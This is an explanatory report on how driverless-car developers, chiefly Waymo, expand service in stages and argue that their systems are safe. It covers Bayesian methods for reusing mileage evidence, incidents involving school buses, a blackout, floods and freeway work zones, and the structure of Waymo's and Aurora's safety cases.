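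Feedback from operation is meant to find hazards before they kill people. Koopman and Wagner want developers to track safety performance indicators, measured quantities tied to claims in the safety case, and to investigate every incident, including near misses. They reject the traditional approach of waiting for a clear trend in accidents and then issuing a recall. If near misses are much more common than crashes, a small fleet can learn from them long before it has had enough crashes for meaningful statistics.

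Developers could easily use positive trust balance as an excuse to launch early. Koopman and Wagner anticipate this and rule out setting low standards at launch and relying on later updates to fix the bugs. Even a small pilot needs a prior judgement that it will be safe enough. But they don't give a number, so two honest developers could follow the same four principles and expand at very different speeds. The approach works best with a confidence horizon. Engineering rigour and safety culture help to justify P, and the horizon limits what the developer may do on the basis of P.

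However, when a developer changes its software based on what it learns from operation, the failure-free miles used to justify the horizon come from an older version.

### What survives a new city or a new version

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much a car's driving record still counts as evidence of safety after a change of city or software. A car has driven n_A miles without a death in City A, and its developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate in City B is no higher than that of human drivers. The assessor was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers in City A, and has confidence φ that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. The same mathematics applies to a software update from Version A to Version B.

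Once the car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that this prior requires in City A, the requirement for City B depends heavily on φ:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent requires 19 million miles in City B because the target allows only 5 per cent of doubt in total, and the record in City A already leaves that much. A longer record in A could make up for the extra doubt. By the same formula, about 93 million clean miles in A would remove the need for any in B.

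The last row requires more than the 69 million miles an assessor would need if they ignored City A and started afresh, because the calculation starts from a weaker assumption about City B. Starting afresh would require being 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than people in City B too. In the calculation, the assessor knows only that B is probably no worse than A.

Too many clean miles in A can eventually lower confidence in B. As those miles accumulate, the assessor becomes surer that the car is nearly perfect in A. The stated beliefs still allow the car to be nearly perfect in A and barely unacceptable in B, and the worst-case prior puts all of the remaining doubt on that possibility. At φ = 99 per cent, this matters only after roughly 14 billion miles. With φ at 95 per cent and slightly different assumptions, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini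 and Zhao, 2021) finds that confidence in B peaks when A has about 500 million miles and then declines.

Their main concern is what "no worse" means and what evidence supports it. If Version B is Version A plus an independent safety monitor, there is a strong argument that B is no worse, because every situation that defeats B should also defeat A. If B is A with some known bugs fixed, φ depends on how often fixes to similar systems have made them worse. Salako and colleagues show that similar wordings can lead to quite different requirements. For example, "B is probably no worse than A" supports less than "A is probably acceptable, and B is no worse". And if an assessor is surer that the car meets its goal in each city than that B is no worse than A, the exact strength of the second belief makes no difference. They warn against picking the wording that gives the most favourable result.

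*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a change of season. The car, its software and the city stay the same, but adverse scenarios fall from 14 per cent of the total in autumn and winter to 9 per cent in spring and summer. The assessor in the example is 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse, and 80 per cent sure for each season that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to support the claim that the failure rate in summer is at most one in 1,000.

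After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. A thousand clean winter scenarios raise it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer conditions are no worse than winter ones. The inputs are illustrative. The example also moves from winter to summer, which is the easier direction to justify. A company that takes its cars from Phoenix to a snowy city would struggle to argue that the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

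A discount of this kind, applied loosely to stage size, makes a large difference. Suppose that a company whose fleet has driven 10 million clean miles plans to drive 10 million more in a new city. If all the old miles count, the ratio of new to past exposure is 1, and with P = 0.9 the worst-case risk is 2.6 per cent. If only a tenth count, the ratio is 10 and the risk is 7.3 per cent. The company would then have to limit the first stage in the new city to a million miles to bring the risk back to 2.6 per cent.

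Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a city where no driverless car has yet had a crash. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. Many of the crashes were minor. The rate of reported crashes ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. A model with a single rate for all cities predicted crashes in a city left out of the data far less accurately than models with rates that varied by city.

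Actuaries handle such differences by combining each city's own record with the average of all cities. The share of the estimate that comes from the city's own record is called the credibility weight. In Jang's data the weight was 0.46 for Phoenix, with 47 million miles, and 0.12 for Austin, with 7 million. Some of the apparent difference between cities may be an artefact, because Jang divided the miles among them by their shares of Waymo's cumulative total. This understates recent driving in a newer market such as Austin and so inflates its crash rate.

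The model's forecasts for cities with no record are very wide. The 95 per cent interval is 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles for Miami, and 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver, the narrowest of the three. The central forecasts, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also suspiciously low compared with the rates in the four existing cities. This is probably because the model attributes a sixfold increase in crashes to the software version that does most of the driving, and apparently leaves this factor out when forecasting for a new city. The widths of the intervals are therefore more informative than the central values, though even the intervals may be too narrow.

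Jang also tried to measure how similar cities are, using their street layouts, populations and human crash records. By this measure Boston is close to San Francisco, and Denver to Austin and Phoenix. But forecasts that used the measure were no better than forecasts that treated all cities as equally alike. Four cities are too few to tell whether the measure is useless. In Jang's simulations, where the measure was correct by design, a single comparison needed about twelve cities to have an 80 per cent chance of favouring it over a simpler measure.

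## Waymo's expansion from Chandler to fifteen cities

Waymo has taken its driverless service through more stages than any other American company. It began in 2017 by carrying volunteers around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. By December 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Waymo counts 13 operating areas, some of which cover several towns. Several of its most serious faults became known only after thousands of cars were in service.

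### From volunteers to an open service

| Date | Place | Who could ride | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Phoenix suburbs, including Chandler | Residents chosen from applicants | Outside passengers, with a test driver at the wheel |
| November 2017 | Part of Chandler | Employees | Nobody in the driver's seat |
| December 2018 | Phoenix suburbs | A few hundred early riders | Fares, mostly with a driver still on board |
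| October 2020 | About 50 square miles around Chandler | Anyone | Driverless rides for the public |
| August 2021 | San Francisco | Selected testers | A dense city, with a driver on board |
| 2022 | San Francisco | Employees, then selected testers | Driverless rides in that city |
| August 2023 | San Francisco | People admitted from a waiting list | Driverless rides for a fare |
| June 2024 | San Francisco | Anyone | No waiting list |
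| November 2024 | Los Angeles | Anyone | A third large market |
| November 2025 | Freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix | The public | Higher speeds |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Invited riders, after employees | A new van in two of the cities, and later snow |

In Phoenix, Waymo carried passengers from outside the company with a driver present, and employees with no one in the driver's seat, before it offered driverless rides to the public. Business Day dates that public service to October 2020.

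Waymo published its evidence for this step later the same month. Its cars had driven about 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, but only 65,000 of them with nobody at the wheel. Even if no one was hurt in those 65,000 miles, that distance was only enough to rule out injury rates above about 46 per million miles, some 60 times the human rate. The decision to open therefore rested almost entirely on supervised driving, simulation and engineering judgement.

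San Francisco is denser and hillier than Chandler, so miles driven around Phoenix were weak evidence of how the cars would perform there. Waymo put drivers back in the cars for its first outside testers in San Francisco, then removed the drivers, first for employees, then for selected testers and finally for people on a waiting list. When it dropped the list in June 2024, it had about 300 cars in the city, and nearly 300,000 people had signed up. By then it had compared its crashes over 7.1 million rider-only miles with those of human drivers.

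The stages then became much shorter. Waymo began serving Austin with Uber in March 2025, then expanded to Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Nashville, Orlando and San Antonio (RTTNews, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026). In July 2026 it announced driverless rides for employees in Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas and Tampa. It had spent several months preparing for Denver by mapping roads, training the system and meeting residents (Hindustan Times, *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that by early September Waymo was gradually admitting the public in three of the four cities, after tens of thousands of people had signed up.

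Waymo changed several things at once in Denver. The city was new to the public service, and Waymo served it with the Ojai, an electric van that runs a newer generation of its software. The company had already tried the van in cities it already served. According to Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, it opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 19 August. That was only two weeks before the Denver launch. Waymo chose Denver partly for its cold weather, but because the service opened in September, it started with little or no record of driving in snow there.

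Waymo applies internal readiness criteria before each launch, but the evidence it gives the public is mostly its overall crash record. That record covered 170 million miles in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026), and more than 220 million by July. All those miles come from places where Waymo already operates, so they are weaker evidence of safety in a new climate or on a new kind of road.

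### Who rides first, and who has no choice

A company that chooses its riders limits the number of trips and gets passengers who will put up with delays and report problems. It can also tell them about the risk beforehand and let them decline. Employees are the easiest group to brief and question, but they may be reluctant to criticise their employer's product or refuse a ride.

Selection also affects who hears about failures. Waymo's early riders in Phoenix and its first testers in San Francisco signed confidentiality agreements. These let a company fix embarrassing mistakes quietly, but they leave outsiders with only the company's account of how the stage went. Riders on an open service can publish failures that a tester bound by confidentiality might have reported only to the company. In May 2026 a rider, Elliot Slade, posted a video from a Waymo car that he said had "blasted through cones"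 in a freeway work zone while police chased it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reported Waymo's decision to suspend freeway rides a few days later.

Selected riders' trips are also a biased sample. Volunteers who like new technology may travel at different hours from parents taking children to school or people catching a dawn flight. Suppose 2 per cent of testers' trips take place during the school run, compared with 10 per cent of the public's. A fault that occurs only near school buses would then appear about one-fifth as often per trip in the test as in the open service. A developer that knows which hours are underrepresented can correct for this by sending out empty cars at those times.

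Riders can decline to use a robotaxi, but the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who share the road with a car that has no one at the wheel have not agreed to take part in its deployment. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The estimate for a human driver may be right, but it comes from Waymo's own model.

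Public bodies can try to represent these people, but local ones have little power over robotaxis in California because the state grants the permits. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) quotes state senator Dave Cortese objecting to this lack of local control. When Waymo received California's first permit for driverless tests in 2018, it promised to notify new communities before expanding into them (Hawkins, 2018), which gives residents time to object but not the power to stop the expansion.

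### Two launches in late 2026

Nuro and Motional, two smaller developers, removed the drivers from their cars within about a week of each other but chose their first riders quite differently.

Nuro supplies the driving system for a robotaxi that Lucid builds and Uber will offer through its app. The three companies had tested with a driver at the wheel since December 2025 and received a California permit for driverless tests in May 2026. Driverless tests began on 24 November in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. The companies plan to carry employees next and the public in the first quarter of 2027. Lucid has a fleet of 100 vehicles, though Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* notes that the companies have not made clear how many will take part at first.

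Waymo chose almost the same towns as Nuro for its driverless tests in 2018, but it didn't offer public rides as far south as Mountain View until June 2025, more than six years later. Nuro and its partners plan to go from permit to public service in less than a year. The technology has improved, and Waymo spent much of the interval on Phoenix and San Francisco, so the difference alone doesn't make Nuro reckless. But Uber has already committed to buying 35,000 of these vehicles, 350 times the current fleet, which gives the partners a strong commercial reason to keep the stages short.

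Motional, which Hyundai backs, opened its driverless service directly to the public. Uber customers in Las Vegas had been riding in its cars with a human at the wheel since March. From 2 December, customers who order an ordinary Uber may be matched with a driverless car at no extra charge. The cars serve only the downtown area, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment sites. Riders can insist on a human driver, and they can call support staff in Las Vegas during the trip.

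Because Motional draws on ordinary ride requests, its passengers should resemble future customers more closely than volunteers would. The sample still leaves out people who refuse the ride and places outside the chosen zones. Motional's passengers also give weaker consent than Waymo's early riders, who had applied to join a trial. A Motional passenger asked for a taxi and has to notice that this one is different. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, said the company would expand first to the places with the most rider demand, which is a sensible business plan but not evidence that the cars can handle those places.

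### School buses

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concludes that other such incidents had probably already happened, based on talks with Waymo and its fleet's mileage, which was then about two million miles a week.

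Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August. Its cars were already designed to make way for "priority vehicles" such as buses, and this had caused no trouble with school buses before. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

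Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all 3,067 systems capable of driverless operation had the fault. It knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and declared a recall, the formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, in December. Waymo owns the cars and had already updated them, so none went back to a workshop.

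At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks of citations, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. At that rate, twenty cars each driving 4,000 miles a month would take more than a year to receive one. The true number of violations was higher, since unrecorded violations don't lead to citations, but this fault could easily have gone unnoticed in a small fleet.

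The same arithmetic applies to software that a company releases in stages. Waymo's faulty release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, three or four weeks after the rollout began. If 5 per cent of the cars had run it for the first three weeks, they would have driven 300,000 miles, with a 77 per cent chance of no citation. A gradual release limits the harm from a common fault, but a fault this rare can go unnoticed during the rollout.

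Waymo's remedy did not end the violations. On 20 November the Austin school district wrote that five had occurred that month after software updates, and it asked Waymo to stay away from schools at the start and end of the school day. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo refused. The update took 12 days to reach every car, so some of the November violations may have involved cars that still had the old software, but this cannot explain the violations in January. By the end of January, Austin had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta nine. Bus-mounted cameras supplied much of the evidence.

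At least one of the January violations resulted instead from a remote assistant's wrong advice, which Markey's office cited. On January 12, an empty car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried the assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the driving software would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

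In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If that is true, later improvements may have worked, but Waymo had told the school districts in December that its fixes were already sufficient. The districts had asked only for a limit on hours, which is the sort of restriction that suits a stage whose safety is in doubt, and it would have applied for a small part of each school day.

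### The power cut and the problem of a shared fleet

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. This worked when one signal failed, but when thousands failed together, requests came in faster than people could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

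If 700 cars asked Waymo's 70 or so assistants for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car in the queue would wait about five minutes. By then, many of the others would have reached another dark junction and asked again.

In response, Waymo announced revised emergency procedures and an update that would give cars information about power cuts in their area, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Only another large power cut would test these changes directly. Holiday traffic caused a different citywide disruption on 4 July 2026, when several Waymo cars in San Francisco got stuck until their batteries ran out.

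Ordinary crash statistics don't capture this sort of risk well. Suppose that each of 4,000 cars has a 1 in 4,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, about one stalls each day, and a day with 50 stalled cars practically never happens. If a shared cause stalls them all at once, all 4,000 stop on the same day about once every 11 years. Both fleets average one stalled car a day. For N cars that each stall with probability p, the variance of the daily count is Np(1 − p) when stalls are independent and N²p(1 − p) when they share a cause, which is N times as large.

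Real fleets fall between these extremes. Human drivers also share causes of failure, such as ice or a confusing junction, but each driver decides separately, as did the five others who passed the bus in Austin. Waymo's cars run the same few software releases, use the same maps and depend on the same assistants, so a car in Phoenix and a car in Atlanta can make the same mistake on the same morning. An area limit protects other cities from the problems of one place, but not from a faulty release that the company installs everywhere.

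A hundred stalled taxis also disrupt a city much more than one does. As a fleet grows, incidents can increase even while each mile gets safer. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Shared software also makes faults quick to correct. Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days, which nobody could do with that many human drivers. But each correction is another release to the whole fleet, and the school-bus fault began with such a release.

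### Floodwater and freeway work zones

Waymo can also respond to a fault by shrinking its cars' operational design domain (ODD). On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed, but still drove in. The same day Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 systems while it developed a permanent fix, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

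Waymo can impose a restriction of this kind in hours, while a software fix takes weeks, but the restriction works only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that a month later, flash floods caught several Waymo cars in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered. Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities.

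The freeway episode lasted longer. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, after testing driverless ones with employees. At the launch, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, said that collisions are more severe on freeways, and that construction and police activity there can differ from what cars meet on city streets. Waymo was banned from California's freeways a year later because of those two hazards.

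The first known failures came in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

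Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled 3,871 systems. The new software recognised work zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a closure. It began the updates on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

During the pause, Waymo stressed that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Thirteen failures in five weeks is few by comparison, but the daily figure combines freeway work zones with those on city streets, where cars move slowly and mistakes are less dangerous. The 13 failures also occurred on only three days. When a confusing closure is on a busy route, every car that reaches it faces the same cones with the same software. The failures are therefore not independent trials, and many clean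 passages elsewhere are poor evidence of how the cars will handle the next confusing closure.

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, though nobody was hurt. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions.

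Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too and returned to freeway testing with specialists at the wheel, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Rides on city streets continued. Philip Koopman, who helped develop the idea of positive trust balance, welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

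Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work before it can return to California's freeways. This will be hard to show through supervised testing, because the incidents that led to the ban came after more than four months of driverless freeway service following the June restart. A few test cars will encounter far fewer unusual closures in four months than the full fleet did.

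## How Waymo and Aurora argue that a driverless system is ready

Test cars may never encounter the rarest dangers, so developers base their safety cases on simulation, engineering analysis and closed-course tests as well as road miles.

A safety case starts with a goal, such as showing that a robotaxi service is acceptably safe in Phoenix. The developer divides this goal into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check, then supports the narrowest claims with evidence. One claim might be that the car can still brake after an electrical failure, supported by tests in which engineers cut the power. If a test fails, they can trace which broader claims depended on its result.

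Other industries argued this way first, often after a disaster. The 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues on Waymo's approach cites the inquiries into the losses of the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle Columbia.

### UL 4600 and checklists of tests

The best-known standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing and standards organisation, produced with the company Edge Case Research. It covers vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* explains that UL 4600 requires developers to set safety goals and argue from evidence that the vehicle meets them, but does not prescribe a particular technology or design process. Developers must consider a minimum list of topics, including towing, recharging and maintenance. They may present the argument in any form.

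By contrast, the programmes that give new cars star ratings use a checklist of tests, such as whether automatic emergency braking works in a fixed set of scenarios. Every car faces the same tests, so buyers can compare the results. But a car could pass them all and still drive around a stopped school bus if no test includes one. UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that its own list of hazards is complete enough. Its disadvantage is that it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage, so two companies can both conform to it while accepting different amounts of risk.

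### From hazards to criteria

The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Nobody can measure that directly, so Waymo needs acceptance criteria, which define an acceptable level of risk, and validation targets, which are the values the system must reach to meet them. For example, a criterion might be that the cars injure cyclists less often than human drivers do on the same streets, and the target would be a particular injury rate.

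Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from how the vehicle is built, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from the rest of the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo checks that its criteria cover the full range of:

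- possible severity, from minor to fatal injuries
- the car's role, as the one that starts a conflict or the one that responds
- skills, which include obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions
- the system's condition, whether normal or degraded by a fault
- levels of judgement, from single events to overall rates

Judging individual events matters because a good average can hide unacceptable behaviour. A fleet that rarely injures anyone could do well on crash rates but still be judged unacceptable because it regularly passes stopped school buses.

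### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

A safety case has to cover behavioural hazards like the one in Santa Monica, where a girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The pedestrian makes the surprising move, so the car is the responder, and she is harmed only if the car is too close or moving too fast to avoid her.

If a child steps out from behind a parked vehicle 12 metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second can stop in time from about 22 miles an hour at most. It stops in under 7 metres from 15 miles an hour, but from 25 miles an hour it hits the child at about 13 miles an hour. The outcome therefore depends on the car's approach speed as well as how quickly it brakes, and the software has to choose that speed before it can see anyone.

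Waymo writes its arguments in tables, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. A simplified, invented entry for this hazard might contain the following:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets by day, the car avoids pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles at least as well as an attentive human driver |
| Why the criterion is reasonable | An attentive driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted or drunk |
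| Evidence | Simulations and closed-course tests with different speeds and distances, and recordings of how fast the cars pass parked vehicles |
| Limitations | The tests include few small children, and simulated pedestrians may not move like real ones |
| Counter-argument | A stricter criterion would allow no collisions at all, but some people step out too close for any car to stop |
| Safety performance indicator | The share of parked vehicles that the car passes too fast to stop for someone stepping out at a set distance |

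Suppose the argument is based on the car passing too fast once in every 10,000 passes, but the fleet's records show that it does so five times. The claim is then no longer adequately supported, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo would have to slow the cars, restrict where they drive or find other evidence. The rate of fast passes is called a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. Injury counts are lagging indicators, and they accumulate slowly. The disadvantage of a leading indicator is that someone must also show that it predicts injuries.

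Waymo tests how its software responds to conflicts that others start by comparing it with NIEON, a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The test covers only these responses, so Waymo needs other methods to find out how often its own cars start conflicts.

### How a tidy argument can hide doubt

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, especially if they write the case after the design is finished. A neat diagram of claims can also make weak evidence look stronger.

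Waymo includes columns for limitations and counter-arguments partly in response to this criticism. Favarò and colleagues also describe a credibility assessment, in which reviewers check whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the overall goal. They examine how rigorous the evidence is and whether it covers the relevant conditions. Other checks test whether staff follow the procedures in practice. Different people write the case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

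These are sensible precautions, but everyone involved works for Waymo, and the public cannot read the counter-arguments. The 2023 paper explains the method but does not present the safety case itself. It includes the caveat that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

The case is supposed to change as evidence arrives. During development, engineers build safety into the design. Before a launch, Waymo uses simulation, road tests and data from earlier versions to predict how the new version will perform. After the launch, it compares those predictions with the fleet's behaviour. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that it will take years to gain high confidence from outcomes such as injuries, so any launch decision rests partly on a forecast. The freeway restart of June 2026 also rested partly on a forecast, and the work-zone incidents in November showed that confidence in the remedy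 had been too high.

### The twelve readiness criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a version of its system is ready for a particular deployment. The criteria also form the main branches of the safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo measures | What counts as passing | How it affects a release |
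|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Probability and worst plausible severity of harm from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Engineers have completed the analyses and verified the resulting safety requirements | Causes of harm above the risk target need mitigation |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Staff have assessed vulnerabilities and dealt with the serious ones | Serious vulnerabilities need repair or a decision by other responsible staff |
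| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements | It passes the measurable checks for each requirement | An unmet requirement goes to risk management if the risk is above "very low" |
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and likely injuries in conflicts that others start | It reaches a minimum score, relative to a model driver, in each group of scenarios | Low scores identify conflicts that the new version handles badly |
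| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | It compares well enough with human drivers, with adequate confidence and evidence of improvement | The result helps approvers judge the planned scale |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and strandings | Rates meet the targets, including those for places near fast roads | The planned scale affects how strict the targets are |
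| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic | It reaches minimum scores and meets target rates for priority rules | Reviewers also examine selected violations individually |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Reviewers judge that it meets targets suited to the setting | Approvers see results from all the criteria for these groups together |
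| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Tests cover enough of these situations, and the car drives proficiently in the key ones | Gaps show where more testing or better software is necessary |
| Conservative severity estimates | Worst plausible harm from each escalated bug | Staff have dealt with every bug within the scope of the review | Severity and cause determine how staff handle each bug |
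| Risk management | Likelihood and severity of harm where behaviour differs from what engineers intended | Reviewers approve every issue above "very low" risk, and staff meet the deadlines | Each remaining risk above that level needs an explicit decision |
| Field safety | New sources of harm in daily service, and the quality of the monitoring | Staff assess new issues for immediate action, and the monitoring programme works well | A serious issue can suspend all or part of the service |

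Favarò and colleagues deliberately omit the numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after agreeing on what to measure. Readers learn that Waymo compares predicted collisions with those of human drivers, but not how much better the software has to be. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which should make it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. Outsiders cannot check whether it follows this practice.

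The reviewers weigh all twelve criteria together, so failing one does not automatically block a release. They do this because there is no accepted formula for adding the risk of a cyberattack to that of a stranded car. This avoids relying on a single number, but it also means they can accept poor results in one area because of good results in another. Favarò and colleagues point out that single events have blocked entire deployments.

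### Who approves a release

At Waymo, each testing method has an owner who reports the results and proposes targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, approves the targets and the release.

The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog, releasing the software to part of the fleet first, capping the fleet's total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. A mileage cap has the same purpose as Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon. Favarò and colleagues don't explain how Waymo calculates its cap.

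Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies this kind of analysis to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and vehicles. If so, the August 2025 release behind the school-bus violations presumably passed a review, even though the criteria already included compliance with traffic rules.

### What the outside audits covered

Waymo sets its own targets, measures its own performance and approves its own releases. Its main response to concerns about this lack of independence is to bring in outside auditors. Waymo (2024) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for working with police and firefighters, and Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had then audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes.

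For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. They compared the safety case programme with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments, and with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. For remote assistance, they examined training and practice and spent several days watching operations. Waymo reports that both programmes met the standards.

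The audits are evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process. But by Waymo's description, the auditors assessed how the company manages its safety case, and did not independently measure how well the cars drive or decide whether its risk targets are strict enough. Waymo has also helped develop industry best practices, so the standard used in the audits is not wholly independent of the company. A sound process does not prevent every error. Two months after Waymo announced the audit of remote assistance, one of its remote assistants gave the wrong answer in the Austin school-bus incident.

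### Aurora's framework and its trucks in Texas

Aurora publishes an outline of its safety case as a tree of claims. The top claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, is supported by five others: the vehicle drives proficiently in normal conditions, stays safe when something fails, improves continuously, copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy organisation. Waymo's tables leave more room to describe limitations, but Aurora's tree shows more clearly how the claims depend on each other. Both companies publish the structure of their safety case but not most of the evidence.

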